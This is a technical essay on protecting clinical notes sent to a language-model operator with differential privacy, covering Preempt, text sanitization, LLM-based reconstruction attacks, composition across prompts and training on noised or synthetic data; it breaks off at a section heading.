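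When a prompt contains an age, salary or medical reading, the model's answer depends on the number, so encrypting the number would ruin the answer. Preempt instead replaces these numbers using metric DP, with the difference between two numbers as the distance. If the true value is x, it sends the value i with probability proportional to e^(−ε·|x − i|/2). Preempt cannot reverse this replacement.

If a note gives one age, 62, and ε = 1, Preempt sends exactly 62 about a quarter of the time, and the typical error is about two years. Seeing the sent age can change the operator's odds between 62 and 61 by a factor of at most 2.7, but the limit between 62 and 52 is about 22,000. The operator therefore learns roughly how old the patient is.

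The program divides ε equally among all such numbers in the prompt. With ten numbers, each gets ε = 0.1, and the typical error in the age grows to about 15 years if the program allows any two-digit age. The user can save privacy budget by telling Preempt how numbers are related. If a note gives height, weight and body mass index, the program can add noise to the first two and calculate the third from them, which uses no extra budget under the post-processing rule.

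Larger numbers, such as a salary in dollars, need a smaller ε. At ε = 1, the typical error would be two dollars, which would still reveal roughly what the person earns. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues advise dividing ε by the largest difference the user wants to hide. To hide differences of up to $10,000 at ε = 1, Preempt would use ε = 0.0001 per dollar, and the typical error would be about $20,000.

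### What Preempt still reveals

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define their guarantee through a game. An attacker writes two prompts, and the program picks one at random, protects it and shows the attacker the result. The attacker then guesses which prompt it was. The attacker's advantage is twice the chance of guessing correctly, minus one, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always guessing correctly.

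The game allows only pairs of prompts with the same leakage. A leakage function specifies what the protected prompt reveals by design. If a program deleted the age from "My age is 26", the function would return "My age is [ ]". With Preempt, the operator sees every word the program did not mark as sensitive, along with the type and position of each marked item.

Suppose the clinic sends "Maria Keller, 62, admitted after an overdose". The guarantee limits how well the operator can distinguish this note from "Anna Brandt, 61, admitted after an overdose", but the operator can still read the word "overdose" and so tell an overdose from a fall. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this gap, with examples such as "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage", which is sensitive although no single word in it is.

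Adding noise leaves a serious gap in a clinic's privacy protection because diagnoses and drug names have no numerical scale on which to add it, and encrypting them would change the question being asked of the model. Format-preserving encryption also fails for items with few possible values, such as the names of the world's 195 countries.

Names are not fully hidden either. The encryption is deterministic and each user has one key, so the same name always produces the same substitute. The operator could tell that five notes concern the same patient without knowing who she is, and combine the information in them.

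As printed, the theorem that states the guarantee also places no limit on the attacker's advantage. Its upper bound is e^(lε), plus a negligible term for the encryption, where l is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two prompts. But e^(lε) is never less than 1, and an advantage cannot exceed 1. Metric DP does imply a useful bound, (e^(lε) − 1)/(e^(lε) + 1). At ε = 1, this bound is about 46% for two ages one year apart and more than 99.9% for ages ten years apart.

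The guarantee also assumes that the program finds every sensitive item. In a test on summaries of books and films, it found 92% of the characters' names. At that rate, the clinic's program would miss 160 of its 2,000 patients' names, which would reach the operator unchanged. The program tended to miss unusual names, which are also the easiest to trace to one person. The final version of the paper handles such errors by adding the missed items to the leakage function, which keeps the theorem consistent but does not protect those patients.

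### How well Preempt works

Preempt did best where the answer did not depend on the sensitive items. GPT-4o translated into German and French nearly as well as it did without protection. On about 50 small retrieval questions, such as which of two credit cards had the higher balance, GPT-4 answered everything correctly. This accuracy depended on substitutes that kept the format of the original items. On a similar set of questions, accuracy fell to 71% when the program replaced items with random strings, and to 77% when it used substitutes of the wrong length.

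On the summaries, GPT-4o's answers scored 0.934 for similarity to its answers on the original text, while an irrelevant answer scored about 0.15. The test only encrypted names and added no DP noise, so it does not measure how much DP would degrade the answers.

Questions about companies' financial reports show how much accuracy is lost, because Preempt had to add noise to nearly every number in them. The median error in GPT-4o's answers was 40% at ε = 0.1, 7.8% at ε = 0.5, 4.1% at ε = 1 and 2.4% at ε = 2. Without noise the median error was zero, although a quarter of the answers were still wildly wrong. A 4% error in a blood potassium reading would rarely matter, but a 40% error could turn 5.0, near the top of the normal range, into 7.0, which is an emergency.

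### What noise on every word costs

Methods that add noise to every word do more damage. Carpentier and colleagues added noise to 1,500 news articles, asked several models to summarise them and scored how close each summary was in meaning to the original article. Without noise, summaries by Llama 3 with eight billion weights scored 0.86 and those by Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.83.

With embeddings taken from Llama 3, no model scored above about 0.12 at any ε up to 250. At ε = 500, a fifth of Llama 3's summaries scored below 0.25 and another fifth above 0.62, so the same ε left some articles usable and others not. At ε = 1,000, the average was back to 0.82. With embeddings from another model, BART, the two larger models' scores levelled off at about ε = 75.

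If a developer gets a useless answer and sends the note again with less noise, each new attempt adds to the privacy loss. Carpentier and colleagues suggest first testing the noised text on a small local model to predict whether the operator's model will give a useful answer. In their best case, this cut the share of prompts that the developer would send in vain from 19% to 7%.

In their results, three small models with between 60 million and one billion weights scored 0.78 to 0.80 on the original articles. This suggests that a clinic wanting only summaries would often do better to run such a model itself than to send heavily noised notes to a stronger one.

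Performance drops similarly on exam questions. Mai and colleagues tested several methods on business questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on which guessing scores about 0.25. GPT-4o scored 0.899 without protection.

| Method | How it changes the prompt | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanText | Replaces words from randomly sized lists of similar words | 0.390 | 0.405 | 0.435 |
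| CusText | Replaces words from short fixed lists | 0.473 | 0.603 | 0.649 |
| DP-Prompt | Has a local model paraphrase the text with added randomness | 0.496 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| CusText+, relaxed | Replaces only private details, from a list of alternatives | 0.694 | 0.758 | 0.754 |
| InferDPT, relaxed | As above, then a local model repairs the answer | 0.712 | 0.758 | 0.763 |

Even at ε = 5 per word, the first three methods lost more than a quarter of the score. The last two did better largely because their guarantee covers only the details that the user marks as private, and only against the alternatives on the list.

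### Is the cost avoidable?

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* that a developer who protects a prompt by randomising it cannot make both privacy leakage and utility loss arbitrarily small. They define privacy leakage as how well the operator can work out the original prompt from the protected one, and utility loss as the drop in performance compared with using the original prompt. A weighted sum of the two is always at least some positive constant.

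The constant depends on the task, so the clinic cannot use the theorem to predict how much accuracy it will lose at a given ε. The theorem also applies only to randomised prompts. Zhang and colleagues leave encryption out of their framework because a closed model cannot normally compute on encrypted text. Preempt avoids the trade-off for names because the model doesn't need the real name, and the user's machine puts it back afterwards.

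Mai and colleagues' SharedRequest also leaves the private details unchanged and hides the real prompt among decoys. For example, in the question "What are the recommended restaurants in Britain?", only "Britain" is private. The user encrypts that word so that only the operator can read it, then sends the question and a list of alternative places to a third party. The third party collects identical questions from many users, adds versions with other places, shuffles them all and sends them to the operator. The operator answers every version, and each user receives only the answer to their own.

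GPT-4o scored 0.900 on the business questions this way, the same as without protection. The score fell to 0.848 when users also shortened their prompts, which makes more of them identical and so cheaper to process. In the best case, sharing the decoys among users cut the cost by more than 80%.

The operator still receives the real question, so the protection depends on how plausible the decoys look. Classifiers that Mai and colleagues trained to pick out the real prompts scored up to 63%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The protection also depends on the third party not sharing what it knows with the operator. A 200-word clinical note is rarely a common question with one detail changed, so few other users would send the same text, and the clinic would have to pay for most of the decoys itself.

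## What an operator can recover from noised text

A developer who noises its notes before upload should assume that the operator knows the noising program and its ε. The guarantee still holds in that case, because it depends only on keeping the random draws secret. The operator also sees every upload from the account and has language models that are good at filling gaps in a sentence.

The operator can also run the noising program on similar texts, such as published case reports, and collect as many pairs of original and noised text as it wants. It learns from these pairs what the noise typically does to a clinical note, without seeing any of the clinic's originals.

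### Why the surrounding words help

Most text methods add noise to each word separately, but the words in a note depend on one another. These methods replace words one for one, so the operator also knows the position of each hidden word.

Suppose the program applies randomised response to drug names, with a list of 20 drugs and ε = 3. It sends the true drug 51% of the time and each of the others 2.6% of the time. The operator receives "ibuprofen". This is 20 times as likely if the original was ibuprofen as if it was metformin, a diabetes drug. But the nearby words concern glucose and diet, and in similar notes metformin appears in such sentences 500 times as often as ibuprofen. Combining the two ratios gives odds of 25 to 1 in favour of metformin, even though the noise replaced the word.

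Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, derive the best guess for an operator in this position. It should choose the original word x that maximises

Pr(y | x) · Pr(x) · Pr(c | x, y)

where y is the word it received and c is the rest of the noised text. The first factor is the probability that the program turns x into y. The second is how common x is in such texts, and the third is how well the rest of the noised text fits x. The word's own ε limits only the first factor.

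Tong and colleagues tested this rule on CusText+ and SanText+, versions of CusText and SanText that replace only the words they treat as sensitive. Their attacker had 1,000 sentences similar to the target texts. It noised each sentence 100 times and trained a small language model to predict whether a candidate word fitted its noised surroundings. For each word it received, the attacker used the first two factors to pick the ten most likely originals, then used the model to help choose among them.

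On film reviews noised with CusText+ at ε = 4 per word, the attack recovered 50.3% of the sensitive words. When limited to one candidate per word, so that context had no influence, it recovered 47.0%. Most of its success therefore came from knowing the program and how common each word was.

An attacker who ignored context recovered 18% of the words in text noised with SanText+ at ε = 2, 65% at ε = 2.8 and 84% at ε = 3.2. Context helped more when the noise was heavier. At ε = 2, the estimated best attack with context did 30% better than the best attack without it.

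Large language models can restore noised text without special training. In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed models a few pairs of noised and original text, then asked them to restore new passages. At ε = 12, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-4o 91%. But the passages came from a public dataset, and Pang and colleagues attribute the result partly to the models having seen the originals in training. A model is unlikely to have seen a clinic's private notes, so these figures probably overstate the risk to such notes.

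### Restoring whole documents

Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test so far in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*. They point out that Tong and colleagues tested only two closely related methods and gave every word the same ε, which made the overall guarantee much weaker for long texts than for short ones.

Meisenbacher and colleagues instead gave every document in a collection the same budget, which they set by multiplying a word-level ε by the average number of words per document. The program then divided that budget equally among the words of each text. Yelp reviews average 209 words, so a word-level ε of 1 became 208 per review. The budgets in their tests ranged from 7 to 6,098.

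They tested four methods. The first two were SanText+ and CMP, the paper's name for adding noise to a word's embedding. The third, Mahalanobis, is a variant of CMP that adjusts the noise for words with few close neighbours. The fourth, 1-Diffractor, arranges the vocabulary in one-dimensional lists and moves each word a random distance along them.

The texts came from three collections:

- 17,295 Yelp reviews by ten authors
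- 709 posts by 50 authors on a mental-health forum
- 12,283 emails by 28 employees of Enron, a US energy company whose emails became public during an investigation

The attacker noised three example texts, put them in a prompt next to their originals, and asked a language model to restore each target text at the same length. The attacker used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on all three collections, and two open models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, on the forum posts and the emails.

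Meisenbacher and colleagues measured how close each noised text was in meaning to its original, on a scale where 1 means the same. They also trained a classifier to identify the author. A static attacker trains this classifier on clean texts. An operator that knows the noising method can instead act as an adaptive attacker, which noises the training texts in the same way as the targets before training.

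On clean Yelp reviews, the classifier identified the correct author 95.0% of the time, compared with about 17% for always guessing the most frequent author. The table gives the adaptive attacker's results on noised reviews, before and after GPT-4o mini rewrote them.

| Method | ε per review | Similarity, noised | Similarity, rewritten | Author named, noised | Author named, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
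| SanText+ | 208 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 82.9% | 68.6% |
| SanText+ | 625 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| CMP | 208 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 73.5% | 25.6% |
| CMP | 4,172 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| 1-Diffractor | 20 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 88.4% | 80.8% |
| 1-Diffractor | 417 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 93.9% | 89.2% |

SanText+ barely hid who wrote the reviews, and attribution accuracy at the third budget, 417, was 86.2%. Even when CMP at its lowest budget reduced the reviews to near-random words, the adaptive attacker identified the author almost three-quarters of the time. For the clinic, the equivalent would be identifying which doctor wrote a note.

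A smaller ε did not always mean better protection. 1-Diffractor at ε = 20 kept far more of the original text's meaning than CMP at ε = 208, because the methods measure the distance between words differently.

Rewriting brought back some of the meaning, but higher similarity does not always mean that the attacker recovered a particular text. On the forum posts, Llama 3.3 raised the similarity of CMP's most heavily noised output to the originals from 0.08 to 0.41, but this made each text no easier to match to its own original. When all 709 posts were ranked by similarity to an original, its true counterpart ranked about 290th on average, both before and after rewriting. The model had probably produced plausible mental-health posts that shared the originals' subject without describing the same people.

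With SanText+ at its lowest privacy budget, by contrast, GPT-4o mini brought the noised text closer to the original, moving the true counterpart from about 53rd place to 13th.

Restored details can also be false. In one Enron email, the writer told a friend about having class all day on a Saturday. SanText+ changed several words, one of them to "headache", and the restored email mentioned a "poor Hannibal" who had a terrible headache. It also correctly kept Karen's name, the birthday and the plan for dinner with David. An operator reading only the restored text could not easily tell which details were real. Restored clinic notes might likewise contain both real and invented symptoms.

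The forum posts provide little evidence about author identification. The classifier scored only 23.9% even on clean posts, and the adaptive attacker got about the same score in nearly every test, apparently by always guessing the same author. All three collections were public, so the models may have seen some of the texts in training.

### When rewriting hides the author

An attacker would rewrite noised text to recover its meaning, but on Yelp, rewriting with GPT-4o mini made the author harder to identify in every test of the adaptive attacker. The "double-edged sword" in the paper's title refers to this effect, shown in the last column of the table.

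A likely reason is that noise leaves traces of the original style. In a published example of heavily noised text, the punctuation and endings such as "'re" and "'ve" survive among the random words, and the text keeps its original length. A classifier trained on noised text can use these traces. Rewriting the text with a language model replaces them with the model's own style and changes the length.

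The effect of rewriting depended on the model and the attacker. Rewriting SanText+ reviews with Gemini raised the static attacker's score from 43% to 58% at the lowest budget. On the Enron emails, rewriting with GPT-4o mini helped the static attacker against every method, and at CMP's highest budget it raised the score from 15% to 29%. A static attacker has trained only on clean text, and the rewritten emails look more like clean text.

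Rewriting protects the author only from someone who never sees the noised version. An operator that holds the noised reviews can train its classifier on those and keep the 73.5% success rate. The clinic would therefore have to rewrite its notes on its own machines before upload, which uses no extra ε under the post-processing rule. Meisenbacher and colleagues recommend this step and suggest that developers test several models to find the best, using only open models if necessary.

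But the rewritten text was often less useful. A classifier that sorted forum posts by condition, such as depression or anxiety, was 71.8% accurate on clean posts, 64.8% accurate on SanText+ output at the lowest privacy budget, and 51.6% accurate after GPT-4o mini had rewritten that output.

### Asking the operator to repair the text

Some methods rely on the operator's model to undo part of the noise. In *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026), a program on the user's machine applies randomised response to every character of the prompt. With an alphabet of 94 printable characters, it keeps each character with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 93). The user then asks the remote model to correct the errors and carry out the task.

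The method assumes that the words people want to hide are rare and the words a model needs are common. A reader can easily repair a damaged version of "Please call a doctor", but if "Chervy" arrives as "Ch%r$y", the name could just as well be Cherry or Sherry.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested this on 1,304 medical records of 296 patients, with GPT-4o mini as the remote model, and counted how many words were recovered exactly. "Identifying words" here means items such as names, locations and phone numbers.

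| ε per character | Chance a character survives | Ordinary words restored | Identifying words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 49% | 17.9% | 0.6% |
| 5.0 | 61% | 42.9% | 6.0% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| 6.0 | 81% | 83.1% | 33.9% |
| 6.5 | 88% | 89.2% | 64.0% |
| 10.0 | 99.6% | 96.9% | 91.1% |

At ε = 5.5, the recommended setting for this model, summaries of the repaired records were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals. The identifying words were recovered about as often as random strings of the same length would be, which suggests that the model mostly read the ones the noise had left intact. A second attempt at repair raised the recovery rate for these words only from 17.9% to 19.3%. But each record contained about 22 identifying items, so nearly every record would probably still show at least one identifying word.

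The operator can read any words the model restores from the noised text. Batan Arachchige and colleagues treat the remote model as the adversary, but they count its recovery of ordinary words as a benefit because they define sensitive words as identifying details. Under that definition, "overdose", "depression" and "insulin" are ordinary words, and a model can restore them from context. The clinic would therefore hide the patient's identity much better than her medical condition.

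The names are also less safe if the operator has a list of patients, such as a leaked insurance file. At ε = 5.5, each character that matches one name but not another multiplies the odds in favor of the matching name by about 245. Two such letters multiply the odds by about 60,000, which is usually enough to pick one name out of 2,000 unless other patients share those letters. A six-letter name keeps four letters on average. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that such a list would help, but they treat its use as a different attack because it depends on outside data.

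### Leakage across linked prompts

The same fact usually comes up more than once. For example, a doctor may ask about the same patient every week. If the program draws fresh noise each time, the privacy losses add up by composition.

At ε = 1, Preempt sends a two-digit age unchanged only about a quarter of the time. If the operator can link sixteen such prompts to one patient and average the ages, the rounded average is exactly right about half the time and within a year of the true age about 97% of the time.

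Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, measured this effect on business figures. Because real companies do not publish their unit costs, the researchers invented 300 firms with known prices and costs, based on public statistics for each industry. The attacker knew the disguising method and the typical prices and margins in each sector, and could link all the prompts from one firm. Its estimate of a product's profit margin counted as correct if it was within 5 percentage points of the true value.

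After one prompt, most of the disguises seemed to hide margins well. Sixty of the firms then asked sixteen questions about the same product, with fresh randomness each time. Guessing from the sector statistics alone would have been right about 20% of the time. The attacker's success rate against Preempt's released code at ε = 2 rose from 18.9% after one prompt to 51.1% after sixteen. It rose from 25.0% to 59.4% against an order-preserving disguise, which replaces numbers at random while keeping their order and has no DP guarantee.

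Reusing the same secret across prompts largely prevented the attacker from gaining by seeing more of them. Against the order-preserving disguise, seeing sixteen prompts raised the same attacker's success by 30 points when each prompt used a fresh secret, but by only 0.6 points when they all used the same one. Li and colleagues prove that, if the values stay the same and the choice of which numbers to show is fixed in advance, prompts that reuse a secret reveal no more than a single exact view of all the disguised numbers. That view can still be revealing. For example, if a program multiplies all prices and costs by the same secret number, every profit margin stays the same and the operator can calculate it from one prompt.

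They also found a flaw in Preempt's released code. The code chooses the range of possible outputs from the size of the true number, so it can turn 99 into 2 but never 100 into 2. An operator that receives a 2 can rule out 100 completely, which no finite ε allows. The usual composition sum therefore does not strictly apply to the released code, although within one range each new prompt does add its full ε.

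Li and colleagues suggest storing one noised value for each firm and field and using a range fixed in advance, but they have not tested either change. Storing values is harder with clinical notes, because a diagnosis may appear in all five of a patient's notes in different words. Small changes in the facts between questions may not protect the data either. With Preempt at ε = 1 or more, extra prompts still helped the attacker when prices and costs varied by up to 5% between questions.

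### Why the attacks do not break the guarantee

None of these attacks contradicts the DP theorem. The guarantee for a single word compares two notes that differ only in that word. Anything the operator can infer from the rest of the note is the same in both, so it counts as prior knowledge. If the rest of a note makes diabetes 99% likely, the operator is 99% sure before it looks at the noised word, and ε limits only how far the noised word can change that belief.

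Even without context, the guarantee often allows more accurate guessing than attackers have achieved. With the 20-word lists CusText normally uses, standard DP at ε = 4 would let an operator with no other clues guess the original word correctly up to 74% of the time. Tong and colleagues' attack, which also used word frequency and context, recovered 50% of words.

The limit is much looser for whole documents. A budget of 208 per review lets the odds between two candidate texts change by a factor of e^208, or about 10^90. That is enough to pick the true text out of any list of candidates the operator could write, so the guarantee permits nearly full recovery. Metric DP usually loosens the limit further.

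Identifying a document's author requires far less information than recovering its text. Under standard DP, an ε of about 5 per document allows 95% accuracy when there are ten equally likely authors. Every privacy budget in Meisenbacher and colleagues' Yelp tests was at least four times that, so their classifiers could succeed without violating the DP guarantee. Reliably hiding the author would require an ε of about 1 for the whole document.

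### How defenders respond

Measured leakage is often far below the worst case. At ε = 208 per review, text noised with CMP had a similarity of 0.17 to the original, and rewriting it with GPT-4o mini raised that only to 0.24. On the Enron emails, at ε = 77, rewriting barely changed the score. In the worst case, the operator is choosing between two known candidates, but a real operator usually has to start from a much wider range of possibilities.

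A failed attack shows only what that attacker could do. An estimate of the best possible attack is stronger evidence, and Tong and colleagues made one for the CusText+ film reviews. They estimated that the best possible attack would recover 52.5% of the sensitive words, close to the 50.3% their practical attack recovered. This suggests that a better attacker with the same information would still miss nearly half of them. No comparable estimate exists for the whole-document tests, and today's operators own much stronger models than GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024.

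Batan Arachchige and colleagues advise choosing ε by experiment, with the strongest available model as the attacker. The clinic can do this well because it has the original notes and can score every attempt against them. The result may not last, because an operator that keeps the noised notes can try again with each new model. The ε bound stays the same however good the models become. A developer that relies on measured leakage is therefore also relying on a prediction about future models.

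Other defenses do not preserve the text's meaning. Mao and Zhao (2026), in *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons*, argue that any method that preserves most of the meaning also leaves clues for an attacker. Their program, CROSS-MAP, moves a text to an unrelated subject but keeps its structure, so a sentence about a thief robbing a bank might become one about a waiter wiping a table. A local model then translates the cloud model's answer back to the original subject. In their question-answering tests, only 3.1% of the sensitive phrases remained in the text the operator received.

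CROSS-MAP offers no DP guarantee, so the only evidence that it protects text comes from attack tests. It also works less well when a task depends on meaning. In a test where the model had to write sentences containing given concepts, its answers overlapped less with the reference sentences when CROSS-MAP was used than when the text was unprotected. A question about whether two drugs are safe together also depends on meaning, because the answer depends almost entirely on which drugs they are.

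## Training on noised data and whether the guarantee reaches the model

Besides trying to restore the noised notes, the operator can train a model on them, which is the service the clinic is paying for. The model then answers doctors' questions, and the operator may keep its weights for years. Whether the notes' privacy level also applies to the model depends on what data it was trained on.

### Why the guarantee carries over

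The clinic adds noise to its notes on its own machines. The operator then trains a model on the noised notes and uses the resulting weights to generate answers.

Suppose the clinic's program M noises every note at ε = 2 per note. Strict local DP at that level would destroy most of the wording, but the argument is the same at any level. Training makes random choices of its own, such as the order in which it reads the notes. Fix one set of these choices. Each possible noised file then leads to exactly one set of weights. Take any collection S of possible weights, and let A be all the noised files that training would turn into weights in S. The weights fall in S exactly when the noised file is in A, so for two datasets D and D′ that differ in one note,

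Pr[weights ∈ S | D] = Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ = e^ε · Pr[weights ∈ S | D′] + δ

This holds for every set of random choices. Because the operator makes those choices without seeing the raw notes, it also holds on average over all the choices. The weights therefore have the same per-note ε and δ as the noised notes.

The same proof covers the model's answers, even if someone asks a million questions and chooses each one after reading the last answer, because the whole exchange is one long computation on the weights. DP-ICL, which adds noise to each answer, uses up privacy budget with every question, but a model trained on noised notes can answer any number of questions without further privacy loss. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) state the general rule that a model trained on DP data is DP with respect to the original data, as is every prediction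 it makes.

At ε = 2, anyone who holds the weights can raise a 1% belief that a particular note records an overdose to at most about 7%. This limit applies only to what the weights reveal about the notes, and does not hide the weights from the operator.

Each of the 10,000 notes goes through the noising program once, separately from the others, so the overall ε stays at 2 instead of adding up to 20,000. Under parallel composition, when DP procedures run on separate parts of a dataset, the overall ε is the largest of their individual ε values.

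Training also leaves the privacy unit unchanged. If the clinic noises its notes word by word, the model has only a per-word guarantee, and the total privacy loss allowed for a whole note is as large as it was for the noised text. Training may hide more of the original notes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Clean data beside the noised notes

The proof requires that nothing after the first step uses the raw notes. Developers can easily break this rule without noticing.

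Suppose the clinic wants a model that assigns diagnosis codes, so it pairs each noised note with the correct code. The operator can then read "depression" beside a note even though the program noised every word of it. A file name such as "keller_maria" would similarly reveal the patient's name. The clinic could apply randomised response to the codes as well. With 50 codes and ε = 3, the program would keep the true code 29% of the time, and the note's total ε would rise from 2 to 5.

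A validation set causes the same problem. Developers often hold back some examples to check how well training is going. The clinic might upload 500 original notes for this purpose, to see how the model does on real text. The operator can read all 500. If it also uses the validation scores to decide which version of the model to keep, the final weights depend on those notes, and the guarantee for them fails against everyone, not only the operator. The clinic could instead validate on published case reports or on noised notes held back from training.

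After training, a doctor who pastes a patient's original note into the model exposes it to the operator, even though the training copy was noised. ε still limits what a doctor elsewhere can learn about the patient from the model's answers alone, unless the operator later trains on its logs. Some services also search the customer's files and attach relevant passages to each question. If those files hold the original notes, the answers are computed from raw data and can repeat it to any user.

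The operator may also have already trained its base model on the data. For instance, the clinic may have published a case report about a patient, and the operator may have included it in the web text used for training. *SynBench* (2025), a comparison of DP text generators, points out that the stated ε and δ do not account for this exposure.

### Repeated uploads and repeated patients

Clinics keep writing notes, so the operator will probably train more than once. If the clinic adds fresh noise to the whole collection every quarter at ε = 2 per note, each note's total ε reaches 8 after a year, unless the clinic stores the first noised copies and reuses them.

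Storing copies does not limit the total ε for a patient who keeps coming back. Five notes at ε = 2 each add up to ε = 10 for the patient, and a patient who comes in every month adds 24 each year. The clinic can prevent this by fixing a budget per patient, for example by noising five notes at ε = 0.4 each or uploading only one note per patient.

Both fixes require the clinic to know which notes belong to whom. Ponomareva and colleagues note that real records never identify people perfectly, but that small mistakes do limited harm. If the clinic registered one woman under two surnames, a guarantee of ε = 1 per file would become ε = 2 for her.

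Some notes concern more than one person, such as a mother and her newborn. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a stricter rule for emails that also suits these notes. The developer counts each email as belonging to everyone who sent or received it, then limits how many of each person's emails go into training.

### Relatives whose records predict each other

Data from other people can also reveal something about a patient. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala made the best-known version of this argument in 2011. Suppose a man lives with nine relatives, and an illness is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. A noisy count of cases at their address at ε = 1 has a typical error of about 1.4, so it easily distinguishes 0 from 10. The noise is large enough to hide one person's record, but it doesn't hide whether the man is ill because all ten records match.

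Local noise has the same weakness. If each of the ten sends a yes-or-no answer by randomised response at ε = 1, and the operator receives seven yeses and three noes, the odds that the household is ill rise by a factor of e^4, or about 55.

Mittal, Liu and Chakraborty argue in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* that DP implicitly assumes that different people's records are independent. They attacked DP results computed from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network, and inferred a user's location by combining the noisy results with data about the user's friends. They proposed a stronger definition, dependent differential privacy, which requires more noise when records depend more strongly on each other.

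Frank McSherry, one of the four inventors of DP, replied in the comments that DP makes no such assumption. It guarantees that nothing bad happens to someone as a result of taking part, however closely the records are related. In the household example, the man's own answer changes the odds by a factor of at most 2.7. If he had refused to answer, the other nine people's answers could still have raised the odds by a factor of about 20. McSherry distinguishes data *from* a person, which DP conceals, from data *about* a person, which it may not. He also asked whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's genetic data to keep their own secret.

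McSherry is right about the theorem, but Mittal and colleagues also worry that engineers apply DP without checking whether related records reveal the secret, so users get less protection than they expect. A clinic that treats whole families could easily make this mistake. The definition Mittal and colleagues propose is hard for a clinic to use because it requires knowing how strongly each pair of records is related, and it does not cover relationships among three or more records.

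The clinic can instead make the household the privacy unit. All of a family's notes then share one privacy budget, which requires more noise. If the clinic keeps the patient as the unit, group privacy still gives the family a weaker limit.

### Who writes the noising program

The operator may offer the clinic a noising program. If the program runs on the operator's servers, the operator receives the raw notes. Even on the clinic's machines, the program can fail if the operator learns its seed, the starting value from which computers usually produce random numbers. Anyone who knows the seed can produce the same numbers again, so the operator could tell exactly which answers randomised response reversed and restore them all. The clinic should therefore inspect the code or use an independent program, and make sure that the seed never leaves its machines.

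An honest programmer can also get the noise wrong. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that textbook code for adding Laplace noise, a common way of protecting counts, can break the guarantee because computers store decimals with limited precision. Some outputs are possible from one input but not from its neighbour, so they reveal the true value. Ponomareva and colleagues cite bugs that weakened or invalidated the guarantee in many implementations of PATE-GAN, a method of generating artificial records. Near and Darais call such pitfalls "privacy hazards" in their NIST guidelines.

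Researchers have tested central DP programs extensively, but *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) finds few tests of local DP, most of them on tables of data rather than text.

A developer can test the program by running it a million times on each of two chosen inputs and comparing how often each output appears. For a yes-or-no program at ε = 1, no output should be more than 2.7 times as frequent for one input as for the other, apart from chance variation. A larger ratio shows that the program is faulty, but a smaller one doesn't rule out a fault that appears only with other inputs.

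### What local noise costs in learning

A clinic that meets all these conditions has a sound guarantee, but the model may have learned little. The count of patients with depression has already shown that local noise is less accurate than central noise at the same ε. The gap widens as more people take part, because every answer sent by randomised response carries its own noise. Among n people, the typical error of the estimated number of yeses is

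√n · e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1)

With n = 10,000 and ε = 1, this error is about 96 people. A central count with Laplace noise has a typical error of √2/ε, or about 1.4 people at ε = 1, regardless of how many people take part.

A trait shared by 50 of the 10,000 people would show up clearly in the central count but be hidden by the noise in the local one. The developer would need about 46 million people for randomised response to match the percentage error that the central method gets from 10,000.

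The gap between local and central error widens with the number of questions. If each person answers ten questions with a total budget of ε = 1, each answer gets ε = 0.1, and the local error on each count rises to about 1,000 people. Having each person answer just one of the ten questions, chosen at random, reduces it to a little over 300, while the central error is about 14. The gap should be wider still for a language model, which has to learn far more than ten things from a clinic's notes.

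### Synthetic notes written at the clinic

The clinic already holds the raw records, so it can be the trusted party that central DP needs. It can use its notes to produce artificial ones under central DP, then upload only the artificial notes.

The guarantee then holds against the operator, as it does with local noise, because the operator receives only the output of a DP procedure. The operator's training, the weights and the model's answers are all post-processing of that output.

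The most direct method has four steps:

1. The clinic downloads an open model to its own machines.
2. It fine-tunes the model on the real notes with DP-SGD, clipping each patient's combined gradient.
3. It has the model write as many artificial notes as it needs. This uses no extra privacy budget.
4. It uploads the artificial notes and deletes the model or keeps it offline.

The operator can fine-tune on these notes with ordinary training, so the clinic does not need a service that supports DP training. Clinic staff can also read the artificial notes before uploading them and remove anything that looks too close to a real patient. Ponomareva and colleagues add that attackers cannot query a model the clinic never releases.

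They recommend this method for large collections, typically those with at least tens of thousands of privacy units. The clinic has 10,000 notes but only 2,000 patients, so it falls short if each patient is a privacy unit. For fewer than about 5,000 units, or for ε below 1, they recommend Private Evolution, which uses the real notes only to cast noisy votes for the artificial notes they most resemble. To protect a patient, the clinic scales down the votes from that patient's five notes so that together they count no more than one vote.

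A third method, DP inference, works the same way as DP-FewShotGen and uses privacy budget for every token it generates. At ε = 10, about 1,000 private texts yield only about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens each.

The conditions on clean data still apply. Private Evolution depends on a good opening prompt, and the easiest way to write one is to read some real notes. If an engineer reads them and asks the model for "notes about patients with Fabry disease", a rare inherited disorder, the prompt reveals that the clinic treats such a patient, and the reported ε does not cover that disclosure.

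### How good the synthetic text is

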